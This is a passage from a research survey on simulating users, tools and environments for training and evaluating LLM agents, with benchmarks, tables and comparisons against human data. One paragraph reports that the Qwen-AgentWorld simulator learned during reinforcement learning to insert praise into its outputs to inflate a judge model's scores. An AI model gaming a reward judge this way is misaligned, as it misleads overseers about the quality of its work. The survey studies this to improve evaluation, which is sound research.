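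The label made conversations much longer and doubled the share of detailed requests, as one would expect from a user who already knows how the conversation will go. The turn-by-turn state corrected most of the excess length but much less of the excess in detailed requests, and on unresolved tasks it matched real people less closely than the label did. All four simulators refined their requests too rarely, including the one without a label, so look-ahead can't be the main cause of that gap.

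The second dataset, ConvApparel-V2, is better suited to testing a change of policy. Paid participants shopped for footwear with 13 assistants that differed in style. The researchers trained simulators on nine of the assistants and tested them with the other four. The simulators made their largest errors with the Efficient Matchmaker, an assistant instructed to use no pleasantries and at most 40 words.

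| User | Words per turn | Negative sentiment | Gradual refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 11.7 | 11.9% | 41.3% |
| Simulator, label | 25.4 | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Simulator, label and system prompt | 13.2 | 16.4% | 32.6% |
| Simulator, turn-by-turn state | 14.1 | 18.2% | 24.8% |
| Simulator, state and system prompt | 11.8 | 12.2% | 40.9% |

In conversations of six or more turns, the variance in how much users wrote across all four new assistants was 7.19 times the human figure with the label alone. It was 1.44 times the human figure with the turn-by-turn state, and 1.07 times with the state and the system prompt. These long conversations are rare, and the 95% interval for the 7.19 figure runs from 1.18 to 16.27.

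In a separate test of frustration, between 75% and 78% of simulated users with the label "ends frustrated" became frustrated with each of the four assistants, so the test could not distinguish good assistants from bad ones. The researchers then gave the simulator a low-patience profile and let the user's state develop. The frustration rate was 38.6% with a dry, technical assistant and 9.8% with a sympathetic one. That ordering is plausible, but the researchers had no group of impatient real users to compare it with. They did have human data for the average-patience profile, where the simulated rates were 10% to 17% and the human rates 8% to 13%.

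### What remains of separability

A simulator given the agent's system prompt no longer describes users independently of the policy, but real users may still behave independently of it. In the example with requests A and B, users behave identically with both agents, yet the share of A among successful conversations rises from ⅔ to ⅚. Any simulator that conditions on an outcome needs information about the policy, even if P(x | h) is the same for every agent. Likewise, *TRACER* (2026) defines the distribution of human conversations as conditional on the assistant's policy. Whole conversations always depend on the policy because the assistant writes half of them.

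With the turn-by-turn state, adding the system prompt raised gradual refinement with the Efficient Matchmaker from 24.8% to 40.9%, almost exactly the human figure. This result is harder to explain, because the history already contains everything the agent did, so in theory the simulator has nothing to gain from the prompt.

One possible reason is that the history was incomplete. Participants saw up to 12 products with pictures at each turn, and if the simulator's text left out some of this, the system prompt may have helped to fill the gap. Another is that a simulator with limited data or capacity can't be accurate everywhere, so it makes smaller errors if it can specialise in the situations that a given policy visits. *Policy-conditioned Environment Models are More Generalizable* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the same benefit in simulated robots, whose physics does not depend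 on the policy. An improvement from policy information is therefore weak evidence against separability.

A direct test would compare how people reply to the same messages after different experiences. A company could randomly assign customers to one of two assistants for a month, then move everyone to a third and compare their replies to identical openings. Differences would reveal memory, adaptation or a changed mix of customers, provided the company also counted those who had left. ConvApparel-V2 can't replace such a test because its participants were paid to carry out assigned shopping tasks and were not regular customers of an airline or a shop.

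A simulator that depends on the policy is also awkward to train against. Reinforcement learning changes the agent's weights but usually not its system prompt, so a simulator conditioned only on the prompt would miss the change. A summary of the agent's behaviour would need rewriting as training proceeds, and the simulator would have to generalise to agents unlike any in its logs. Even a policy-independent simulator becomes unreliable when a changing agent steers conversations toward situations the logs don't cover. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) suggests keeping simulated stretches short and regularly retraining the simulator on new conversations with people. However, an agent that sees only one or two replies ahead may never learn that a clarifying question helps later in the conversation.

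Separability is easier to defend when the history includes a customer's earlier sessions. Much of the effect of memory and adaptation is then visible, and the same rule may again describe replies to every assistant. If the mix of users changes, an evaluator can weight each group by its new share, provided the logs record the traits that differ. Neither correction accounts for factors that the logs leave out.

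For the rest, a developer has to deploy the agent, collect new conversations and train again. Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind can converge if the environment responds smoothly enough to the policy and the training objective includes a strong enough regularization penalty. The resulting policy is approximately the best response to the users it has produced, but a different policy could still do better, as in their example with actions a and b.

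## User simulators compared with people

A simulator can answer every assistant by the same fixed rule and still answer in ways no customer would. To find such differences, some researchers compare simulated conversations with conversations people had about the same tasks. Others train assistants against different simulators and then have people judge the assistants.

### How developers build simulators

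Developers of dialogue systems used simulated users long before language models existed. A rule-based simulator stored a goal, such as a destination and a date, and supplied each part when the system requested it. A statistical simulator sampled its replies using probabilities estimated from logs, such as how often callers changed the date after hearing a price. Both kinds usually exchanged coded moves with the system, such as "inform: date", instead of free text.

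User simulators today are usually general language models prompted to play the user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compares three such prompted simulators with a fine-tuned one. All four start from the same open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and receive a summary of what the user wants.

- The plain role-player also gets instructions to act as a human user and avoid too much detail.
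- A second role-player starts each conversation with a real user's opening message from WildChat.
- A third gets a persona drawn at random from a list, such as an impatient user who expects short answers.
- The fine-tuned simulator has learned to predict the users' messages in WildChat.

A language model wrote the summaries from recorded conversations, which could introduce some look-ahead bias. Role-playing models are popular as user simulators because they require no human data. But developers train general models to be helpful and explicit, which customers often are not.

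Some newer simulators receive further training after learning from human text. *OdysSim* (2026) adds reinforcement learning on specific simulation tasks. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulator to write a private thought before each message, using conversations in which people reported why they wrote what they did. It also rewards the simulator for 13 behaviours found in real users, such as gradually changing a request or not properly answering a clarifying question.

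### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people recruited online. The participants played the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, with three conversations per task, all with an agent based on GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

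Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them compare how simulators and people write:

- **Style** covers features such as message length and politeness.
- **Information** covers how much customers reveal and how early.
- **Clarification** covers questions, hedging and pushback.
- **Reaction** covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

For a feature with average M among simulated users and H among people, the score is

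100 · 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For instance, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3% of people's messages, which gives a score of about 48.

The outcome score compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. The researchers sort the tasks into five difficulty levels and find the absolute difference between the two success rates at each level. They then average these differences, weighted by the number of tasks at each level, and subtract the result from 100. The rating score compares the model's answers to a survey about the agent with people's answers to the same survey.

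| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Outcome | Rating | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 88.9 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
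| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 59.2 |

The row for people shows how well separate groups of participants agreed with each other. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, almost 17 points below people. The largest gap was in style, where the best model scored 60.8. Models that were better in general were not reliably better simulators. Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.6, below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude Opus 4 scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

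### Easier customers

Simulated customers tend to write complete, polite messages and volunteer information early. In one comparison, 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. The human participant typed a name and postcode, then a user ID, was later unsure which order it was, and finished in eight turns. GPT-4o gave the same name and postcode in full sentences, wrote that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

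User simulators also object less than people when something goes wrong. In an airline task, the agent was looking at the wrong reservation. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologised, asked for help finding the right one, and told the agent to add three bags to the reservation it had open.

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. Most general-purpose simulators raised this rate, in one case to 77.8%. If a simulator raised every agent's score by the same amount, developers could still use it to decide which agent is better. The study doesn't show whether simulators do this, because people talked to only one agent. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the test of five simulators with an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the simulators ranked in largely the same order, but the researchers had no new human conversations to compare the results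 with.

These success rates come from τ-bench's automatic check of the database, and participants often disagreed with it. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. A participant may not notice that the agent changed the wrong item, but the check can also reject a solution that a customer would accept.

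The participants were also playing assigned customers, using goals and booking details shown beside the chat, and had no trip or money at stake. A language model then screened the conversations and removed those with careless role-play or survey answers. In a test on 51 conversations, it wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 good ones. If it was more likely to reject terse or erratic participants, the remaining data would make people look more orderly than they were. All participants lived in the United States, and most spoke English as their main language. The index therefore measures how closely a model resembles paid role-players from one country. A real customer about to miss a flight may behave differently from both.

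### Training assistants against different simulators

A simulator used for training does not have to resemble people in every respect, as long as the assistant learns something that helps it with people. To test this, Suh and colleagues trained several copies of one assistant with the same algorithm and the same judge models, changing only the simulator.

They then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants. At each turn, participants saw both replies and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from there for at least five turns.

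| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain role-player vs starting model | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained on fine-tuned simulator vs starting model | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained on fine-tuned simulator vs trained on plain role-player | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training with the plain role-player had no measurable benefit for people, while training with the fine-tuned simulator had a moderate benefit. The study with people did not include the better role-players. On WildBench, a set of 1,024 real requests judged by language models, assistants beat the starting model 55.4% of the time after training with the plain role-player, 59.9% with real opening messages, 61.3% with personas, and 68.4% with the fine-tuned simulator. People might therefore also have noticed some improvement from training with personas. WildBench's requests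 and the fine-tuned simulator's training data both come from WildChat, which could increase that simulator's advantage.

The benefits also depend on the task. Training on the fine-tuned simulator instead of the plain role-player raised the share of satisfied requirements by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. The human study used only writing tasks, where a realistic user seems to matter most.

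Larger models helped only the fine-tuned simulators. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistant's win rate against the starting model was 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. With role-players given personas, the win rate was 61.3% using the original 14-billion-parameter model, and switching to newer models did not change it significantly (60.0% with Qwen3-14B and 63.3% with Qwen3-32B). This may be because a larger model can fit human messages more closely if it trains on them, whereas a more capable role-player just writes more fluently.

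Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. The table shows average judge scores out of 100.

| Simulator used in the test | Starting model | Trained on plain role-player | Trained on role-player with personas | Trained on fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
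| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other WildChat data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator did best in every row. The assistant trained on the plain role-player gained 20 points when tested with the same role-player, but only 12 with the fine-tuned simulator. People saw no clear improvement in this assistant, so even a test with a more realistic simulator can overstate what an assistant has learned. Part of the 12-point gain may come from the judges, because the models that scored this test also supplied the training rewards.

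The assistants were small, with 3 billion parameters in the main experiments and 1.5 billion in another. A much stronger assistant may already handle vague or impatient users well and so gain less. The experiments also did not include tools or service rules, and the paper leaves τ-bench to future work.

### Why UserLM-8B scores low

UserLM-8B, an openly available simulator fine-tuned on the users' side of WildChat, scores 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, lower than 22 of the other 30 models. Yet Suh and colleagues used a very similar method to build the simulator that produced the best assistants in training. The findings are compatible, because the index study did not train assistants against UserLM-8B, and Suh and colleagues did not calculate the index for their simulator.

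A τ-bench customer must follow a detailed brief that may include a user ID, several items and instructions about what to accept if the first request fails, whereas a WildChat simulator needs only a general aim. UserLM-8B sometimes lost track of its role and introduced itself as a customer service agent. Its messages contained an average of 4.8 strings that looked like ID numbers, compared with 2.6 in people's messages. The agent succeeded less often with all four specialised simulators in the index study than it did with people, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute to the simulators' poor instruction following. A simulated customer who gives the wrong order number makes the task harder in a different way from an impatient person.

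The models also differ. Suh and colleagues started from a model already trained to follow instructions, which may have helped their simulator stick to its aim. Model size is a less likely explanation, since their 7-billion-parameter simulator trained assistants almost as well as their 14-billion-parameter one.

MIMESIS is the best evidence that a simulator fine-tuned on human messages can score high on the index. It has 9 billion parameters and was trained on human conversations, then with reinforcement learning that included customer-support scenarios. Phan and colleagues report that it scores higher on the index than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, those three simulators gave success rates of 82.4% to 84.4%. The rates for all the purpose-built simulators were within 10.3 points of the human rate, which the paper gives as 63.6%. However, 63.6% is also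 the rate that people achieved with GPT-5.2 in the original study. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, some of the apparent inflation could come from the newer agent.

They also trained agents against MIMESIS and against GPT-5.5, then tested them in eight environments with nine other simulators. The agents trained against MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1 for those trained against GPT-5.5. This agrees with the results of Suh and colleagues, but no people took part in the test.

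The index and the training experiments measure different things. One sixth of the index depends on how a simulator rates the agent, which doesn't matter for training if separate judges provide the reward. The four scores for writing compare averages of simple features, many of them counts of words and phrases. An assistant may learn more from a user who occasionally withholds a fact or rejects bad work than from one whose average politeness matches that of real users. UserLM-8B's reaction score was 80.0, above GPT-4o's 72.4, but this score counts signs of frustration whether or not the agent had made an error.

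### Testing the measures

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether such measures detect a bad simulator. They used real sessions in which people and an agent made things such as web apps and designs. A simulator replayed each session with a new agent, once normally and once with a deliberate fault in the simulator. The ten faults included pursuing a different goal, approving broken work and favouring one agent.

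A measure detected a fault if it reliably gave the faulty version a lower score. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten. Sets of measures from three other studies detected five or six. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but this is weaker evidence because they designed both the faults and the measures. The User-Sim Index was built for customer service, so it may do better there.

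One example shows why it is not enough for a simulated user to write like a person. A user wanted a name, logo, banner and description for a video channel. One agent delivered the image files, while another supplied only text prompts for generating them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

They then compared six simulators on 351 sessions. Here the human data came from people pursuing their own goals, which avoids the main weakness of the τ-bench study. No simulator was best on all three main measures: ranking agents, matching the behaviour of users as a group, and staying faithful to each user. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 with a detailed user profile scored highest overall, with 70 out of 100. MIMESIS-9B scored lowest, with 51, despite its good results on conversation benchmarks. It received only a goal and the agent's text, which is a disadvantage when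 the user needs to inspect files.

The ranking results matter to developers who want to use simulators to choose between agents. Each simulator's ranking of nine agents was compared with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The best simulator, from an earlier project called SimulatorArena, reached a Kendall correlation of 0.67, which means it ordered 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly and reversed 6. The simulator based on Sonnet 5 matched users' behaviour more closely but reached only 0.44, with 26 pairs correct and 10 reversed.

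### Less cooperative personas

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to make an overly cooperative simulator, GPT-5-mini, more difficult by prompting it for gradual disclosure, varied tone, uncertainty, pushback and frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and emotional language became rarer instead of more common. They tested only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might work.

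Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, search for better prompts automatically. The search starts with a program that writes personas for a task. A language model repeatedly edits the program, and the search keeps versions whose simulated users look human to a classifier and cover the range of behaviour found in real conversations. The successful programs give concrete instructions, such as answering only one requested field at a time, whereas the original ones used general traits such as "terse".

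On airline and retail tasks with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the customer, the default simulator averaged 57.1 on the four writing scores of the User-Sim Index. Personas from a single prompt lowered this to 48.9, and evolved personas raised it to 74.5. The search had optimised many of the same features, so a higher score was to be expected. In a blind test, which provides more independent evidence, sixteen people read 87 conversations and judged the user to be human in 80.4% of cases with evolved personas, 46.5% with the default simulator and 80.0% with real people.

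Chopra and colleagues also fine-tuned one agent on conversations with the default simulator and another on a mixture that included evolved personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the agent trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the other. The paper describes this difference of 6.9 percentage points as a 23% improvement, which is the relative gain. If each agent had half the chats, a simple 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +19 points, so it could be due to chance. A comparison that adjusted for the task was more favourable to the agent trained on the mixture, giving it about twice the odds of success. Participants again played assigned roles, and the interface suggested what they might say next.

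In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), Kantharuban and Mueller contrast human messages with a generic simulator's replies to separate what is typical of people from what is typical of the model. They also compare existing methods and find that the ones that best imitate users are often not the ones that best reproduce agents' success rates.

### Calibrated Interactive RL

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, propose fine-tuning the simulator on users' messages first, then freezing it and training the assistant against it. They support this with a bound on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between an assistant's expected return with real and simulated users:

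|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ R_max · Σᵢ (H − i) δᵢ

H is the number of turns, which are numbered from 0, and R_max is the largest possible reward per turn. The error δᵢ is the average total absolute difference between the real and simulated probabilities of the user's next message. Early errors count more because they affect every later turn. If δᵢ is 0.1 at every turn and R_max is 1, the bound is 1.5 for 5 turns and 5.5 for 10, so it grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.

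This growth depends on a reward at every turn. In the experiments, the only reward comes at the end and lies between 0 and 1. A standard argument then gives a worst-case bound of half the sum of the errors, which is 0.25 for 5 turns and 0.5 for 10.

The errors are averages over the conversations that the new assistant would have with real users, so a developer can't estimate them from an old assistant's logs alone. The bound holds without separability as long as δᵢ uses people's actual responses to the new assistant.

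The experiments trained Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, on document editing and mathematics tutoring. BLEU measures how closely the edited document matches a reference text.

| Training | Editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed conversation logs | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the prompted simulator made the assistant worse at editing than no training did, and the fine-tuned simulator reversed that decline. In mathematics, the difference between the two simulators is within the variation across three runs.

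The "human" messages in these experiments came from another language model, Qwen3-235B, prompted to play the user, although the paper describes the method as aligning the simulator with human behaviour. The same model played the user in the final tests and judged the answers in mathematics. The results therefore show that an assistant does better with one simulated user after training against an imitation of that user, but the experiments did not test whether the method would help with people.

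## Simulating tools, terminals and websites

An airline's booking system is in some ways easier to simulate than the airline's customers. It has no moods or habits, and its dynamics are separable as long as the software doesn't change. Examples are also plentiful, because the log of every agent run includes what the tools returned.

But a simulator usually can't see the airline's records, so it has to make up the search result in line 5 of the Denver conversation. Any plausible flight will do, but the choice then constrains every later reply. A second search must return the same 9:05 flight at 169 dollars. After line 8, a lookup of the reservation must show Saturday's date, and the flight may have one fewer seat. Some changes are invisible when they happen. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting report.txt. The terminal prints nothing,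 but a later command to display the file must produce an error.

A perfect predictor would need no separate memory for this. If the history h ends with the agent's call a, the probability of the reply x is

P(x | h) = Σₛ P(s | h) · P(x | s, a)

where s runs over the possible states of the hidden records. Once line 5 is in the history, every state with a different fare has probability zero, so a repeated search returns 169 dollars with certainty. Language models only approximate this, and their errors add up over a long run. If a simulator gets each reply right 98% of the time, independently, only 55% of runs with 30 calls will be free of errors.

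A simulator cannot recall some facts from memory, such as the current contents of a website or the version of a compiler on a particular machine, so it can only make up plausible ones. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratizing Tool Learning* that this is often enough for training. An agent learning to use a weather tool needs to pass the right city and date and read the answer correctly, and it can learn this even if the reported weather is made up. Made-up answers would be a problem if the agent had to find out a real fact.

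### Environments written as code

A language model can write a tool as a program instead of generating the tool's responses itself. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) automates this. It reads existing collections of tasks and infers what kind of environment each task needs. Language models then plan the environment's records, rules and tools, and write them as a Python class. A testing agent makes 100 calls, some of which should fail, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. A checking agent reads the code, the result and the change in the records, and judges whether the tool worked correctly. Song and colleagues discard any environment that passes fewer than 85% of these tests.

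The final set has 191 environments, averaging 18.6 tools each, and about 7,000 tasks. Each task has short programs that check the final records, and the reward is the share of checks that pass. An agent that passes three of four checks gets 0.75, regardless of the steps it took.

A program keeps a record of what it has done, which solves the consistency problem. It can still be wrong, since language models both wrote and tested it. An environment that misbehaved in 15% of its tests could have stayed in the collection. An invented airline also may not work like a real one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* points out that some environments, including search engines and many live online services, are impractical to write as programs.

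### Giving the simulator the records

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) uses environments from EnvScaler to test how well language models can stand in for such programs. The model is given the complete records, the agent's call and the tool's source code, so no state is hidden from it. It must write the tool's reply and list every change to the records. The correct answers come from running the real code. The benchmark has 400 such cases from 167 environments, and the table shows how often seven large models, answering without reasoning first, got the final records exactly right.

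| Changes the call makes to the records | Weakest model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 22% | 50% |
| 3 to 6 | 8.5% | 17.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 4% | 28% |

The models nearly always identified calls that changed nothing, but were poor at working out what other calls changed. When a call made exactly five changes, no model was right more than 4% of the time. Some models did better on calls that made more than five changes, because many of those calls repeat one simple edit across many entries.

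These scores probably understate the models' ability, because one wrong field fails the whole case and some fields hold clock times that nobody could predict from the code. Models that reason first might also do better. But some errors are hard to notice. When a call made three or more changes and the model got the records wrong, four of the seven models still wrote exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of cases. A simulated booking system might correctly answer "Reservation updated" but fail to charge the card, and the agent would have no sign of this until a later call.

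Anyone who has the records and the code can run the tool itself, so this set-up is useful mainly for diagnosis. It shows that hidden state is only part of the problem, because models also make mistakes when they can see everything. A fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters scored 45.3% overall, compared with 42.3% for the best large model, but it too scored close to zero on most calls with five or more changes.

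### Keeping notes

When there is no code to run, a simulator can keep a record of its earlier replies. In a simple version of this, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*) generated 15,096 tasks, each with its own set of about four imaginary tools, and had a language model play the tools. The simulator's prompt lists all earlier calls and replies for that task, across all of the agent's attempts, so an equivalent call gets the same reply. This matters for GRPO, where an attempt could otherwise score worse than the rest of its group just because a tool answered differently.

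The list works for tools that only look things up, but it could cause the errors it is meant to prevent when a tool changes records. As Lyu and colleagues describe it, the simulator matches calls by tool and arguments alone, so an assistant that looked up a reservation, changed it and looked it up again would get the old reservation back.

Training with these tasks raised Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 15.0% to 34.5% on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. Much of the gain seems to come from leaving details out of the training tasks, so that the agent has to ask a simulated user for them. With fully specified tasks, the score was 22.0%, the same as after training on mathematics and search problems alone. Replacing the tool simulator with a much larger model made no difference.

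Long and colleagues keep more elaborate notes. Their system, Trace2Env, is for cases in which the original environment is gone but recordings of it remain. It first turns the recordings into a "worldbook", which lists the possible actions, the kinds of state to track, rules that seem to hold, and the recorded examples behind them. During a run, a language-model agent plays the environment in four steps:

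1. It looks up relevant entries in the worldbook and in its notes on the current run.
2. It marks which recorded examples apply. Some are useful only for their format, since a file that existed in an old recording may not exist now.
3. It proposes a reply together with a list of changes to the state.
4. A harness checks the changes on a copy of the state and, if they are valid, saves them.

To test this, Long and colleagues had an agent play two text games inside the simulator, ALFWorld (household tasks) and SciWorld (science experiments), and then repeated its actions in the real game. The plain version of the simulator receives only a description of the environment and the history.

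| Game | Simulator | Success in the real game | Success in the simulation | Success after replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Plain prompt | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld | Plain prompt | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld | Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

In ALFWorld, the agent did better in the plain simulation than in the real game, but almost none of its simulated successes were real. In one run, it tried to place a tissue box with the command "put", which the real game doesn't recognize. The plain simulator accepted the command and stayed consistent with that mistake until the end. Trace2Env reported that nothing had happened, and the agent then found the correct command, "move".

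This example involves a missing fact about the game more than a failure of memory. Both can matter, and comparing two complete systems does not separate their effects, but a test with single replies gives some indication. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulator, the plain prompt averaged 69.5 out of 100 over seven environments. Adding the notes and checks without the worldbook raised this to 70.8, adding the worldbook as plain text raised it to 74.4, and the full system scored 75.9. Knowledge of the environment therefore contributed more than the notes did, although notes should matter more over a long run than in a single reply.

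### Learning the dynamics from logs

A developer with many recordings can instead train a model to predict the replies. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, an earlier benchmark paper by Wang, Todd and colleagues, tested models without such training on state changes in text games. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites it as evidence that off-the-shelf models are unreliable.

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small open models on 40,000 recorded runs for each of three text games, 70,000 for an online shop, and 160,000 single calls to web services. The table shows how often the predicted reply matched the real one exactly. The last column is the success rate after replay divided by the agent's success rate in the real environment, averaged over seven agents.

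| Environment | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Replay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shop) | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (web services) | 0.0% | 48.9% | – |

Exact matching is a strict measure because the same content can be worded differently. TextWorld, for example, can describe one situation in several ways. On StableToolBench, the fine-tuned model's word overlap with the real replies was about 79%, far above its exact-match score.

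In ALFWorld, the fine-tuned model did about as well as Trace2Env, which had a replay ratio of 0.91, although the two tests used different agents. The fine-tuned model needed 40,000 recorded runs, while Trace2Env used 40. It also received the full starting state, including what was inside closed drawers, so it didn't have to invent hidden facts and keep them consistent. In WebShop, it had no such description, so it had to make up search results. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, the replay ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

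The simulator's accuracy also depended on which agent was using it. All the game recordings came from GPT-4o. In SciWorld, the replay ratio was 0.90 for GPT-4o but 0.70 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, whose less purposeful actions led to situations that the recordings rarely covered. The game's rules are the same for both agents, so the lower ratio reflects a gap in the data and isn't evidence against separability. In a smaller experiment, the ratio for GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.49 to 0.81 when the 4,000 training runs came from four different agents instead of GPT-4o alone. The average rose from 0.83 to 0.91 for all agents outside the training mix and hardly changed for those in it.

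Li and colleagues then tested whether the simulators were useful to agents. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and can't be undone, so they let agents simulate it first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%. GPT-4-turbo's rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with two checks, but only to 25.6% with fifty. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that more checks give the simulator more chances to wrongly predict success for a bad purchase. Li and colleagues point to a different reason, that repeated checks change the agent's context and behaviour.

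*From Word to World* (2026) also fine-tuned agents on 1,000 successful runs from either the simulator or the real environment. In SciWorld, the simulated runs were as useful as the real ones, and combining both sets worked better than either alone. Teaching an agent to predict its environment before reinforcement learning also helped, with a gain of 15% on SciWorld in the published version of the paper.

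### Qwen-AgentWorld

The largest effort so far is *Qwen-AgentWorld*, from June 2026. It trains one model to simulate seven kinds of environment: tools that agents call through MCP (a common protocol for connecting models to software), search engines, terminals, software repositories, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. For the last three, the model predicts a text description of the screen. The model comes in two versions, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters.

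The data include more than 10 million recorded interactions. Some come from agents that the Qwen Team ran on its own servers and virtual machines, some from public terminal recordings and tool logs, and the rest from agents the team had used while developing other models. Each training example begins with a description of the environment, the available actions and, in many cases, the starting state. Training has three stages:

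- **Continued pretraining** teaches the model what environments return. The model also reads texts on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control, because simulating a hospital's software requires medical knowledge. A loss mask reduces the weight of uninformative replies. If a tool mostly repeats the agent's request, only 5% of the reply's tokens count.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** teaches the model to reason before it predicts. The team generated three attempts for each of 10,250 examples and kept the best one if it was good enough, which left 7,094.
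- **Reinforcement learning** rewards accurate predictions. A language model compares each prediction with the real reply and scores its format, facts, consistency, realism and completeness. For some examples, fixed programs also check whether the prediction is right. The judge's scores count nine times as much as these checks.

The judge requires an exact match for the output of a calculation or a file the agent has just written. Timestamps, process numbers and any software version the simulator had no way of knowing only need to be plausible.

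During reinforcement learning, the model learned to exploit this judge by adding praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. The fixed checks and the exact-match rule reduced this benefit. The team also tried asking the judge only whether a reply could have come from a real environment, but the model barely improved, because a judge can't give a useful answer when a prediction is almost identical to the real reply.

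The finished models can simulate tools very literally. To predict the size of a file, one model took the file's text from several turns earlier and counted the characters one by one, including line breaks, reaching the correct total of 53. When a program used a random number generator, the model identified that it couldn't work out the values and reproduced only their format.

The team tested simulators on 2,170 replies from real environments, all from tasks kept out of the training data. GPT-5.2 was the judge, and scores run from 0 to 100. The last column averages all seven kinds of environment, including three not in the table.

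| Simulator | MCP tools | Search | Terminal | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B | 68.24 | 37.82 | 57.73 | 68.49 | 58.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.10 | 37.26 | 53.69 | 66.29 | 58.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.90 | 29.30 | 57.51 | 64.55 | 57.80 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35B | 64.79 | 36.69 | 53.96 | 65.63 | 56.39 |
| Qwen3.5, 397B | 68.31 | 30.81 | 55.30 | 64.44 | 54.74 |
| Qwen3.5, 35B | 57.87 | 25.98 | 46.13 | 47.58 | 47.73 |

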